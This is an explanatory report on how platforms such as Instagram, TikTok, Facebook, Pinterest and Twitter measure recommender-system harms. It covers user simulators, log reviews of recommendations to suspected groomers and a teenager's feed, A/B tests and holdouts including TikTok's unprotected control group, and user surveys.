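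*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group mostly at Meta, proposes a design for simulated users of recommender systems. A simulated user reviews recommendations and reacts over several rounds, and the recommender learns from the reactions. The goal is to keep users coming back. A recommender could do well by that measure while showing harmful posts to people who find them hard to resist, so a safety test would need a separate measure of what the simulated users saw.

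Language models are still poor at predicting what a particular person will do. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-4.1, by then an older model, predicted a user's exact next action about 21.5% of the time, and SimUSER, a purpose-built simulator, did so 24.2% of the time. An operator may not need such precision, since errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but it does need to know whether the simulation correctly predicts the effect of a change.

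The best check on a simulator is a past A/B test. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) included one in a benchmark with 64,729 real shopping sessions from a large Asian online shop. They simulated a change to the recommendations and compared its effect with the one measured on real shoppers. The closest match came from a simulator they had trained on real sessions. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) used 55 past experiments on a food platform and judged simulators by the number of pages users visited. Shops have plenty of data on clicks and purchases, but records of scammers or teenagers in distress are much scarcer. An operator therefore can't assume that a simulator validated on shoppers would also work for these groups.

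Simulated A/B tests can also lose the benefit of random assignment. A language model fills in details about a user that its instructions leave out, and the version it is shown may influence those details. For example, a model told that an app has strict new age checks might simulate a younger user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) therefore argues that such an experiment is really an observational study. Its method is to ask the simulated users about traits such as income, education and religion, then adjust the results for the differences.

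Simulated attackers can also be too agreeable. Companies train most language models to be helpful and harmless, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on such models often drift towards consensus in simulated social media discussions, where real users would keep arguing. Such an agent would make a poor scammer, and a platform that resisted it might still be easy for a real scammer to exploit.

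Many of these simulators don't run on the platform's real code, which is WW's main strength. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), for instance, replays the same conversations with and without moderation, but on a simplified network. An operator could use it to compare moderation strategies, but not to find faults in the code that would carry them out.

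## Reviews of recommendation logs, single accounts and failures

Operators can use their logs to study what their systems have already done, without simulating users. A typical log entry records which account or post the system recommended, to whom and when, and what that person did next. Outsiders can record the recommendations that a test account or a volunteer receives, but only the operator can look up which accounts its software recommended to people it suspects of preying on children, or reconstruct everything one user saw in a given week.

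Analysts begin such a query by listing the accounts that worry them. They pull every recommendation those accounts received over a fixed period and count how many pointed to people at risk, such as minors. They do the same for ordinary accounts as a comparison, then check how many recommendations led to a follow request or a message. Analysts can also start from the people at risk and look up who the system recommended to them, or start from a harmful contact and find the feature that led to it. Meta has produced all these kinds of figures, most of which became public in court.

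### Whom Instagram recommended to suspected groomers

In June 2019, executives at Facebook (now Meta) received an internal report titled "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram". The report used "groomers" for accounts whose behaviour towards children looked predatory. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram suggested groomers follow, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented the report in May 2025, in its antitrust case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

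Racket News' *Matching Teens to "Groomers" Was Once Part of This Company's Business* quotes one slide, according to which Instagram had recommended nearly 2 million minors to groomers in the previous three months, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

The 22% is a share of recommendations, not of the 2 million minors, so multiplying the two numbers does not establish that 440,000 minors received a request from a suspected groomer. If Instagram had recommended each minor to five groomers, there would have been 10 million recommendations and 2.2 million requests, with several going to some minors and none to others.

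Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts that are suing Meta, dates the 2 million and the 22% to 2023. That date is probably wrong, because the brief quotes the same phrase that appears on the 2019 slide, although a 2023 document may have repeated the old figures.

The FTC's figure for the main result differs slightly from one quoted by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the court quoted a June 2019 document in which teenagers were 26% of the people recommended to groomers. The FTC's figure counts recommendations rather than people, which could explain the difference.

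The document quoted in New Mexico also suggests why the share was so high. In internal tests, users who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts, and Instagram's Explore page showed them photos of teenagers. The ranking system based its recommendations to groomers on the accounts they followed, as it does for other users.

Meta had flagged these accounts for their behaviour towards minors, so even a system that ignored the flags would probably have recommended more minors to them than to the average adult. It might have recommended just as many to a youth football coach. Recommending a child to a groomer is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but to learn whether Instagram treated groomers differently from other adults with similar contacts, Meta would have needed to compare them with unflagged adults who followed as many minors.

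The 7% also matters because it can include groomers Meta hasn't detected. Suppose 1,000 adults each receive 100 recommendations, and one of them is a flagged groomer. Together they receive about 7,000 recommendations of minors, of which the groomer gets 27. If Meta detects only half of groomers, a second groomer among the 1,000 also gets about 27, but the query counts that person as an ordinary adult. Cutting off the flagged account would therefore stop only half of the recommendations of minors that reach groomers.

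A rule against recommending minors to adults they aren't already connected with would stop both without requiring anyone to identify the groomers. The New Mexico court ordered Meta to apply such a rule to users in the state after finding that recommended connections between adults and adolescents caused the most significant harm in cases of grooming and sexual extortion. Adults may still search for a particular minor by name.

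Even this rule requires Meta to know who is a minor. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reports that a 2018 internal document attributed weak enforcement on Instagram partly to the company's failure to collect users' ages. Meta has since built models that estimate age, but Lieff Cabraser quotes an internal document calling them "totally blind" to adults who pose as minors. The rule would not stop an adult who registers as a 15-year-old, and a log query would count that account as a child's.

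Meta told Racket News that the 2019 study was six years old and showed one piece of its child safety work, and that it had spent years refining the signals it uses to detect such accounts. It also said in its response to the FTC that it had begun work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults.

### The audit of recommendations to teenagers

The school districts' brief also alleges that, in a 2022 internal audit, Meta found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potential violators to teenagers in a single day. These were accounts that Meta suspected of inappropriate interactions with children.

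The brief does not give the total number of recommendations that day or the number of teenagers who were recommended one of these accounts. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate a teenager's chance of seeing such an account or tell whether Instagram was doing better or worse than in 2019.

Meta generally responds to such findings by saying that in 2021 it introduced technology to identify adults who had shown potentially suspicious activity, such as being blocked by a teenager. "We don't recommend these accounts to teens, or vice versa," the company said in a statement quoted in *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (Griffin and Wagner, 2025). The audit came after that launch, but its findings and Meta's statement could both be true if the auditors' list of suspects included more accounts than the technology blocked.

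An auditor should search the logs for more accounts than just those the filter is supposed to block. If Meta's staff had searched only for those accounts, they would have found none as long as the filter worked, no matter how many other dangerous adults it let through.

Meta's staff also traced harmful contacts to their source. The New Mexico court quotes an October 2020 chat in which an employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". Excluding pairs of adults and minors from the feature could therefore have prevented up to 80% of these connections, or fewer if some of the adults had then found the same children by searching. The figure does not show that the feature was unusually dangerous, because it might also have produced 80% of all new connections.

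New Mexico had cited internal messages about this feature in its original lawsuit. Meta replied that the state was relying on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", as Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare*.

### One teenager's last two weeks on TikTok

An operator can also use its records to examine a single account in detail. In March 2023, TikTok wrote a 14-page review of the account of a 16-year-old from New York who had died by suicide in February 2022. The review is under a court seal, but *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that gives the review's main figures.

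The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his final two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. The records also showed that TikTok, as part of an experiment, had left his account without its protection against filter bubbles, which nobody outside the company could have discovered. TikTok says it is committed to user safety.

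The figures describe what he saw and cannot establish why he died. They also cannot separate the ranking system's influence from his own choices, since someone who is already unhappy may watch sad videos for longer and so receive more of them. TikTok's logs could help by showing whether the share of sad videos rose before he had searched for any or lingered on them. If it did, the ranking system probably started the increase.

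It would also help to know how unusual the feed was. "Sadness" is a broad theme that could include break-up songs as well as videos about self-harm. If such themes filled 20% of a typical 16-year-old's feed, 73% would be extreme, but if they filled 60%, it would be much less so. To estimate how many teenagers have feeds like his, TikTok could have a classifier apply the reviewers' labels to a random sample of teenagers' accounts and count how many feeds passed, say, 50%. In August 2026, two US senators wrote to TikTok asking for the unredacted review and the data behind it (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

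### What a count of violations would have missed

If TikTok's moderation had removed every violating video from this feed and the mix of other videos had stayed the same, 81% of the remaining videos would still have been about sadness or personal struggles. The feed would have had a perfect score on a test that counts only violations.

Even the 10% that broke the rules would barely have changed an average over all views. If one account in 10,000 had such a feed and everyone watched the same amount, those accounts would raise a platform's prevalence by 0.001 percentage points, for example from 0.100% to 0.101%.

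The Instagram recommendations are a more extreme case, because a child's ordinary profile breaks no rule, so recommending it to a groomer adds nothing to prevalence. At the New Mexico trial, Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that Meta's published enforcement reports assess the company's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. This is partly unfair as a description of the prevalence figures, since Meta samples all views, not just posts that its classifiers have caught. But Lubin was right that the figures leave out much of what endangers teenagers, including whom the platform introduces to them. The court found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

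### When Facebook's demotion stopped working

Logs and internal measurements can also show that a safeguard has failed. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims. Instead, views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

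The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. Their investigation found that the feed had also failed to demote Russian state media, which Facebook had recently promised to stop recommending, and posts that probably contained nudity or violence. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

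Meta confirmed the incident. A spokesperson said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and had traced them to a software bug. Meta said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. The company did not explain what the bug was.

The internal report stated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This seems to mean that up to half of views took place while demotion might not have been working properly. It does not mean that half of the views were of harmful posts.

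The 30% figure is easier to interpret. When a demotion fails, a post returns to the position set by its predicted engagement, so it can gain views without being boosted. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) nevertheless described the bug as promoting posts that Facebook meant to demote. If demotion had failed completely for these accounts, a 30% rise in views would mean that it normally cut their views by only 23%, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. If it normally cut views by much more, it must have failed only some of the time or for some of the posts. Facebook had not disclosed how strongly it demotes posts, so outsiders could not tell which was true.

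Facebook found the problem through its effect on the feed, which is a slow way to find an intermittent fault. Engineers could check the safeguard directly by comparing the score of each post marked for demotion before and after the demotion step. If the score didn't fall, the step failed, even if total views of misinformation looked normal that day. This check might have exposed the fault sooner if it was already affecting some posts.

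In March 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer send private messages on Instagram to teenagers who didn't follow them. Lieff Cabraser quotes internal documents from a "sitewide emergency event" in February 2022, which showed that teenagers were still receiving message requests from adults they had no connection with. Half of all message requests to teenagers came from adults.

The brief lists several causes. The block did not cover users whose age Meta could not predict, or senders who had stated no age. It also let through senders outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers but might not have been. These gaps were in the rule, so a test that only checked whether the software followed the rule would have passed. To find them, staff had to compare the messages teenagers received with what the company had promised.

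### Where reviews begin

A log query is only as good as the list of accounts it starts from. According to Racket News, Meta explained that some people show possible signs of predatory behaviour without breaking a firm rule. Some of the 2019 "groomers" may therefore have been harmless. If a third of them were harmless adults with average recommendations, minors would have made up 37% of the accounts recommended to the real groomers, instead of 27%. The true correction is probably smaller, because Meta would most likely have wrongly flagged coaches and other adults who know many children.

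The length of the list also depends on how the operator looks for offenders. A Meta researcher warned of 500,000 child exploitation cases a day, but the company told reporters that the number "significantly reduced" after it improved its measurement technology, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta researcher warned of 500K child exploitation cases daily*. The drop could reflect fewer false alarms, but it could also reflect a stricter definition that excluded real cases. Meta could check the list against offenders the police had identified independently, and count how many were on it before those offenders contacted a child.

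Many reviews begin only after someone outside the company raises a concern. TikTok examined the teenager's account a year after he died, when Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. It also investigated its live-streaming feature after a report in Forbes. It found a "high" number of underage streamers receiving virtual gifts, bought with real money, for undressing, according to *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). The Instagram studies and the Facebook investigation show that operators can also find problems without an outside prompt.

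Reviewing only cases that ended badly makes it hard to tell which features of a feed are warning signs. TikTok could match each teenager who came to harm with several who did not, but who were the same age and used the app about as much. Reviewers could then label all the feeds without knowing which teenagers had come to harm. If sad videos dominated the feeds of 60% of the harmed teenagers and 10% of the others, such feeds would be a useful warning sign, even if the teenagers' distress had partly caused them.

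## Experiments on live users

Matching teenagers by age and screen time still leaves differences that nobody recorded, such as how unhappy each of them was to begin with. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning versions to users at random. If a million randomly chosen users get a new version and another random million keep the old one, the two groups will contain almost the same share of unhappy teenagers and live through the same elections, school holidays and disasters. If the first group then sees 10% fewer self-harm videos, and the gap is too large to be chance, the new version caused it.

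Without randomly assigned groups, an operator that launched a safeguard for everyone in May and saw a 10% fall by July could not tell whether the safeguard or the summer holidays had caused it.

Most A/B tests last days or weeks. The operator then gives the better version to everyone and no longer has a comparison group. It can keep measuring the effect if it leaves a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version after the launch. The benefit of a safeguard may fade as uploaders learn to disguise their videos, or grow as users' histories fill up with other subjects, and a two-week test would miss both changes.

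### Why rare harms are hard to detect

To find out whether a change reduced prevalence, the operator has to measure a small difference between two uncertain numbers. By the standard that Pinterest uses for its daily estimates (80% of real changes detected, 5% false alarms), it needs roughly this many labelled views in each group:

labelled views ≈ 15.7 ÷ (prevalence × relative change²)

If views were independent, detecting a 5% drop from a prevalence of 0.1% would take about 6.3 million labelled views per group. It takes more in practice because views by the same person tend to be similar, and so add less information than views by different people.

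Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, and labelling enough views for each experimental group every day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for a single category of content. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the company has used since January 2026, which needs fewer labels. It relies on the classifier scores Pinterest already has for every view and uses labels only to calibrate them.

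The analysts divide the scores into ranges. From the sample that a language model already labels for Pinterest's daily prevalence estimate, they calculate what share of views in each range really belongs to the category. They then apply those shares to every experiment:

estimated prevalence = sum over all ranges of (the group's share of views in the range × the labelled prevalence in the range)

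Here is an invented example with three ranges.

| Score | Labelled prevalence | Views in the old version | Views in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 7% | 6% |
| Above 0.7 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Estimated prevalence | | 4.1% | 3.3% |

Pinterest does not have to label any views from the experiment itself. The system covers about 100 experiments and 250 groups a day, more than 20 times as many as Pinterest could cover on the same budget by labeling their views directly.

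### How well Pinterest's method works

Xu and colleagues checked the method by labelling views from each group in three real experiments. The first experiment filtered out Pins with high scores in either of two categories. The second only changed an icon in a menu, so prevalence should have stayed the same. The third targeted a small part of the first category.

| Experiment | Direct labels | Calibrated scores |
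|---|---|---|
| Filter, first category | 3.61% to 2.91% (down 19%) | 3.81% to 2.78% (down 27%) |
| Filter, second category | 1.32% to 1.01% (down 24%) | 1.36% to 0.87% (down 36%) |
| New icon, first category | 3.44% to 3.31% (could be chance) | 3.39% to 3.40% (could be chance) |
| Small part of the first category | 3.83% to 3.67% (could be chance) | Down 4.2% (unlikely to be chance) |

The last row is the main argument for the method. The direct labels also indicated a drop of about 4%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. The scores allowed a new comparison every day, and the treated group's estimate was lower 11 days in a row. If the change had no effect, each day's difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the treated group would be lower on all 11 days about once in 2,000 tries.

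That reasoning treats each day as a fresh test, but the same people stay in the same groups throughout. If the treated group happened to have slightly fewer fans of the category, its estimate could be lower every day even if the change had no effect. The icon experiment raised no false alarm, which is reassuring, but it is only one experiment. Pinterest could measure the false alarm rate by comparing many pairs of random groups that received identical feeds.

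The filter experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The scores overstated the drop by about 40% in one category and 50% in the other. Xu and colleagues' own figures show that one estimate from the scores, 0.87%, was just below the direct labels' margin of error, which started at 0.91%. They nevertheless state that every estimate fell within the margin of error, and regard the two methods as agreeing.

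Chance may explain part of the gap, but the filter also removed Pins using the same scores later used to measure its success. If the feed replaced them with similar Pins just below the cut-off, the scores would underestimate how many of the replacements belonged to the category. An operator that tuned a filter with this method could keep improving the measured result without improving the feed as much.

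Across about 300 checks, the 95% range from the scores contained the direct estimate 92% of the time, and the two methods' ranges overlapped 96% of the time. Overlap is a lenient standard, since two accurate, independent ranges of equal width would overlap about 99% of the time. Some checks compared the scores with the same stream of labels used to calibrate them, which makes agreement more likely. The checks measured prevalence within a group, but product teams act on the difference between groups.

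Xu and colleagues describe two conditions that can make the method unreliable. When a category is rare, high score ranges may contain too few labelled examples, so Pinterest merges neighbouring ranges until each has enough. The same score can also correspond to different probabilities for different subjects. For example, an image that scores 0.6 for being AI-generated may be more likely to be AI-generated if it is art than if it shows home decor. If an experiment moved views from one subject to the other, the estimate would be wrong, and Pinterest does not yet check for this automatically.

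The two categories in these tests made up 1% to 4% of views, and Xu and colleagues don't name them. Violations that make up 0.1% of views or less would be a much harder test.

### Politics in Twitter's feed

When Twitter (now X) introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological one. By 2020 this holdout group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the team worked at Twitter, which makes this one of the few large tests that an operator has run on its own ranking system and published in detail.

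They counted how many people in each group encountered at least one tweet from a given set, meaning that at least half the tweet was on their screen for half a second. From this they calculated:

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the tweets' reach.

The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Germany was the only country where the difference could have been due to chance.

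When the team measured each politician separately, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach the same 10% of users in the chronological timeline, and ranking doubles each one's reach to 20%. If both reach the same 20%, their party's amplification is 100%. If ranking shows each of them to a different extra 10%, the party reaches 30% of users and its amplification is 200%.

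Far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief. But that finding is about who posted the tweets, not what they said, and a moderate politician can post something hostile. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the content of tweets and found that, relative to a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking favoured tweets that were more partisan or more hostile to the other side.

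The ranked feed still affected users in the holdout, because they saw tweets that other people had retweeted, often after finding them through the ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the measured differences, so the real effects are probably larger. Safety tests have the same problem. If a new ranking system discourages people from posting abuse, users in the control group also see less of it, and the test understates the benefit.

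Twitter had also used the holdout for years to improve its ranking, so the system being tested kept changing. The results apply to the ranked feed of mid-2020 and don't show which part of it favoured the right.

### Meta's election studies and the emergency changes

Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes how Meta brought in outside academics for its studies of the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. Meta said it had no power to restrict or alter the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

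In one of the studies, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. According to University College Dublin, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors. Meta has cited the project as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

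The dispute began when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the article had not accounted for emergency changes to the feed. Facebook had made these "break-glass" changes around the election to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that the changes had systematically reduced misinformation. Facebook made 63 such changes in 2020, and the public does not know the timing or exact effects of most, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes.

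The randomized comparison is still valid for the weeks in which it ran, but it may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked feed. Suppose 4% of posts in the ordinary ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, the emergency changes cut this to 2%, and the chronological feed has 3%. Ranking would then reduce exposure to these sources during the emergency but increase it in a normal month.

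Meta could help settle the matter by publishing the dates of all 63 changes and the daily results for both groups. If the gap between the feeds jumped whenever Facebook switched a change on or off, the study's average would not reliably show the effect of the ordinary feed. The finding on attitudes is harder to reinterpret because people's attitudes during the emergency cannot show how they would have responded to three months of the ordinary feed.

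### TikTok's unprotected control group

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. It withheld the protection from a control group of 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, without announcing that it would do so. This became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on the sealed review of the account of the 16-year-old who had died. TikTok had randomly assigned him to the control group on January 25, 2022, less than a month before his death.

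The review called the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). Users could spend up to a year in the control group. The review recommended cutting the group to less than 1% of users and the test to seven days, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*.

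TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. *The Headline Shook Me* reprints the Bloomberg article containing this fuller reply.

The group's size gives some indication of what TikTok could measure. The table shows the smallest drop that TikTok could reliably detect among 150 million users, using the same 80% and 5% standards as before. The percentages in the headings are assumptions.

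| Control group | Users in a harmful filter bubble (1% of users) | Users with a very rare harm (1 in 10,000) | Users active on a given day (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (150,000 people) | 7% | About 70% | 0.6% |
| 1% (1.5 million) | 2.3% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 10% (15 million) | 0.8% | 8% | 0.06% |

If filter bubbles were this common, a control group of 150,000 would have been enough to show whether the protection worked, since useful protection should reduce them by far more than 7%. A group of 15 million is mainly useful for detecting tiny changes in how much people use the app, which fits the review's reference to daily active users, or moderate changes in very rare harms. Detecting changes in rare harms could be a safety reason for a large group, but it applies to the most serious harms, where withholding protection is hardest to justify.

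The recommended seven-day limit would also have drawbacks. If TikTok selected a new 1% of its US users every week, up to half of them could spend a week unprotected over a year, although the total unprotected time would fall by 90%. Holdouts are usually kept to show how a feed changes over months, and a week may be too short for that.

New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok, alleging that the company had made the app "less safe by design" for the control group. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (quoted in Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

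The two sides compare the control group's feed with different things. That feed was no more dangerous than it had been before the launch, but it was more dangerous than the feed of the other 90% of users if the protection worked. TikTok could have removed that difference at any time.

### Safety controls that allegedly did nothing

New York also alleges that TikTok gave some users fake safety controls, as reported in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026). The claim, which a judge unsealed in October 2026, concerns Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. According to the lawsuit, TikTok ran repeated "ghost" or placebo tests in 2023 on thousands of people, including children, who tried to use the tool and believed they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who got the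 working tool to see how it affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

The complaint quotes a product manager who objected internally that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

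Using a placebo serves a scientific purpose. People who press a reset button are often unhappy with their feeds, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Pressing the button may also change how they behave, for instance by making them scroll more hopefully for a while. If the button does nothing for some users, operators can separate the effect of the reset from the effect of pressing the button.

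But the deception creates a risk that an ordinary holdout does not. Users who know that the feed is still bad can close the app, block accounts or ask for help, but those who believe the problem is fixed may do none of these things, and may take the next run of upsetting videos as proof that nothing works. TikTok could have told users that their reset would take effect on a random day in the next week, then compared those already reset with those still waiting. This would have measured the effect of the reset without lying to anyone, though it would not have isolated the effect of pressing the button.

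### When an operator may withhold protection

Without a control group, an operator may never learn whether a safeguard helps. Software that breaks up runs of sad videos might also hide videos by people who have recovered, or lead a lonely teenager to search for worse ones. Launching it for everyone could leave millions of people with a safeguard that does nothing or makes matters worse, even if doing so feels safer than withholding it from a control group.

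A wrongful death lawsuit filed in Delaware in July 2026 compares such tests to loosening the belts in children's car seats to see whether more seats sell. The comparison works best when the company already knows that the protection prevents injury, as with seat belts. TikTok may not have known this about its new feed, but *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* argues that launching the change for 90% of users suggests that the company already expected an improvement. A stronger expectation makes it harder to justify leaving anyone out, especially people who never agreed to take part.

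Even if the uncertainty was genuine at the start, it should have shrunk as results came in. A stopping rule, written before the test begins, sets out which results will end the test and who has the authority to end it. For example, the operator could agree to give all users the safeguard as soon as it has clearly halved the number of users in harmful filter bubbles. If the operator checks the results repeatedly, it should set a stricter threshold for ruling out chance, because ten checks of the accumulating data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have almost a one-in-five chance of producing at least one false alarm.

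A rule for the whole group would still not help one person whose feed deteriorates quickly. Software that breaks up clusters of harmful videos must first detect them, so an operator could run the same detection silently on the control group. If, for example, half of someone's feed over two days was about despair, the software would record the result and switch on the protection for that person. The operator could still count how many people in each group reached that point, without leaving any of them unprotected.

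A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who had not known about the experiment, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not address these points directly. Excluding minors protects them during the test, but the operator then doesn't learn how the protection affects the users it may most want to protect. It could instead give every minor at least the best protection available and test whether a stronger version works better.

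The outcome being measured also affects how long a test lasts. There is reason to stop a test of whether a safeguard reduces harm once the answer is clear, but a test of how much it reduces use of the app can always be extended to measure a smaller effect. The two US senators who asked TikTok for the review accepted that testing effectiveness is common practice, but objected to what they saw as a fixation on engagement. In questions published by Senator Blackburn's office, they asked for every metric TikTok used, any risk assessment it made beforehand, and what the test found about the protection's effectiveness.

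An operator can reasonably want both measurements, and Ofcom already tells some services, in its codes, to collect safety metrics when they test recommender changes. The decision is harder when a safeguard works but makes people use the app less. The senators also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or significantly changed a proposed safety feature for that reason. If an operator decides before the test how much use it will give up for a given reduction in harm, its staff can check the final decision against that commitment.

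## Surveys that ask users what they saw

Operators also ask users directly, usually with a short questionnaire in the app, because logs don't record that a message frightened one user or that a run of gym photos left another miserable. People who label samples of views miss these reactions too, since they check each post against the written rules.

User reports are a poor substitute for surveys because few people file them. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of surveyed users had a bad experience on Instagram each week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, which is two out of every 10,000 people who had a bad experience.

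### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The 51% matches the main result of the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, which Instagram ran in the summer of 2021. Instagram (2024) described the survey in internal slides that became public as a court exhibit. An older Instagram survey focused on experiences that broke the rules, while the new one covered 22 problems drawn from all the ways users had given the company feedback. CrisisTalk reports that the sample was 237,923 people and that Instagram planned to repeat the survey every six months.

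Instagram asked each person in a random sample of users about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. If they reported any problems, the software selected one for follow-up questions about where on Instagram it had occurred, how often, who was responsible and how they had felt.

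The figures for the youngest users became public piecemeal. Rozen (2026) reported two of them from a deposition of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

| Experience in the past week | Share of users aged 13 to 15 | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% | Bejar's testimony |
| Were bullied | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls | Court exhibit |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 14.6% of boys, 27.4% of girls | Court exhibit |
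| Saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see | Nearly 20% | Mosseri's deposition |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | About 8% | Mosseri's deposition |

Bejar first sent different figures to Meta's executives. In October 2021, he told them that 24.4% of this age group had received unwanted advances in the past week and that 21.8% had been targets of bullying. The research team later revised the first figure to 13%. Bejar did not explain the revision in his testimony, but the rate nearly halved without a new survey, so it depends heavily on how the analysts processed the answers.

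The overall figure of 51% is also less informative than it sounds. The 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so many people who never reported content had nothing to report. But each person answered only five questions, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 problems must have been higher.

### How far to trust the answers

Mosseri testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company does not generally share their results. His criticism of the method is fair. People forget minor incidents, and they remember upsetting ones as more recent than they were, which raises the rate reported for the past seven days. Offering "more than 7 days ago" as a separate answer helps because people can use it to report older incidents.

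Careless answers distort estimates most when the experience is rare. If 2% of teenagers who had seen no self-harm ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, a true rate of 6% would appear as about 8%. An operator could estimate how often this happens by adding a question about something impossible, such as using a feature that doesn't exist.

Inviting users at random doesn't produce a random sample of answers either. Upset users may be more likely to respond, while those who left Instagram after a bad experience never see the questionnaire. The order of the questions probably introduced another bias. Instagram asked people their age last, and about a third of respondents gave up before then. Only those who had reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before reaching the age question.

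Suppose half of all 13- to 15-year-olds had a bad experience, and 60% of them reached the age question, compared with 75% of the others. The measured rate for this age group would then be 44% instead of 50%. Errors in self-reports can therefore make a problem look smaller as well as larger.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. The bullying question covered insults, threats, damage to someone's reputation, exclusion and inappropriate contact, so a teenager whose friends had left them out of a group chat gave the same answer as one who had received a threat. The question about sexual advances included no definition, but the recipient knows better than any reviewer whether an advance is unwanted. Across all ages, 93.8% of those who reported unwanted advances said they came from someone they didn't know, so flirting between friends can't explain most of them.

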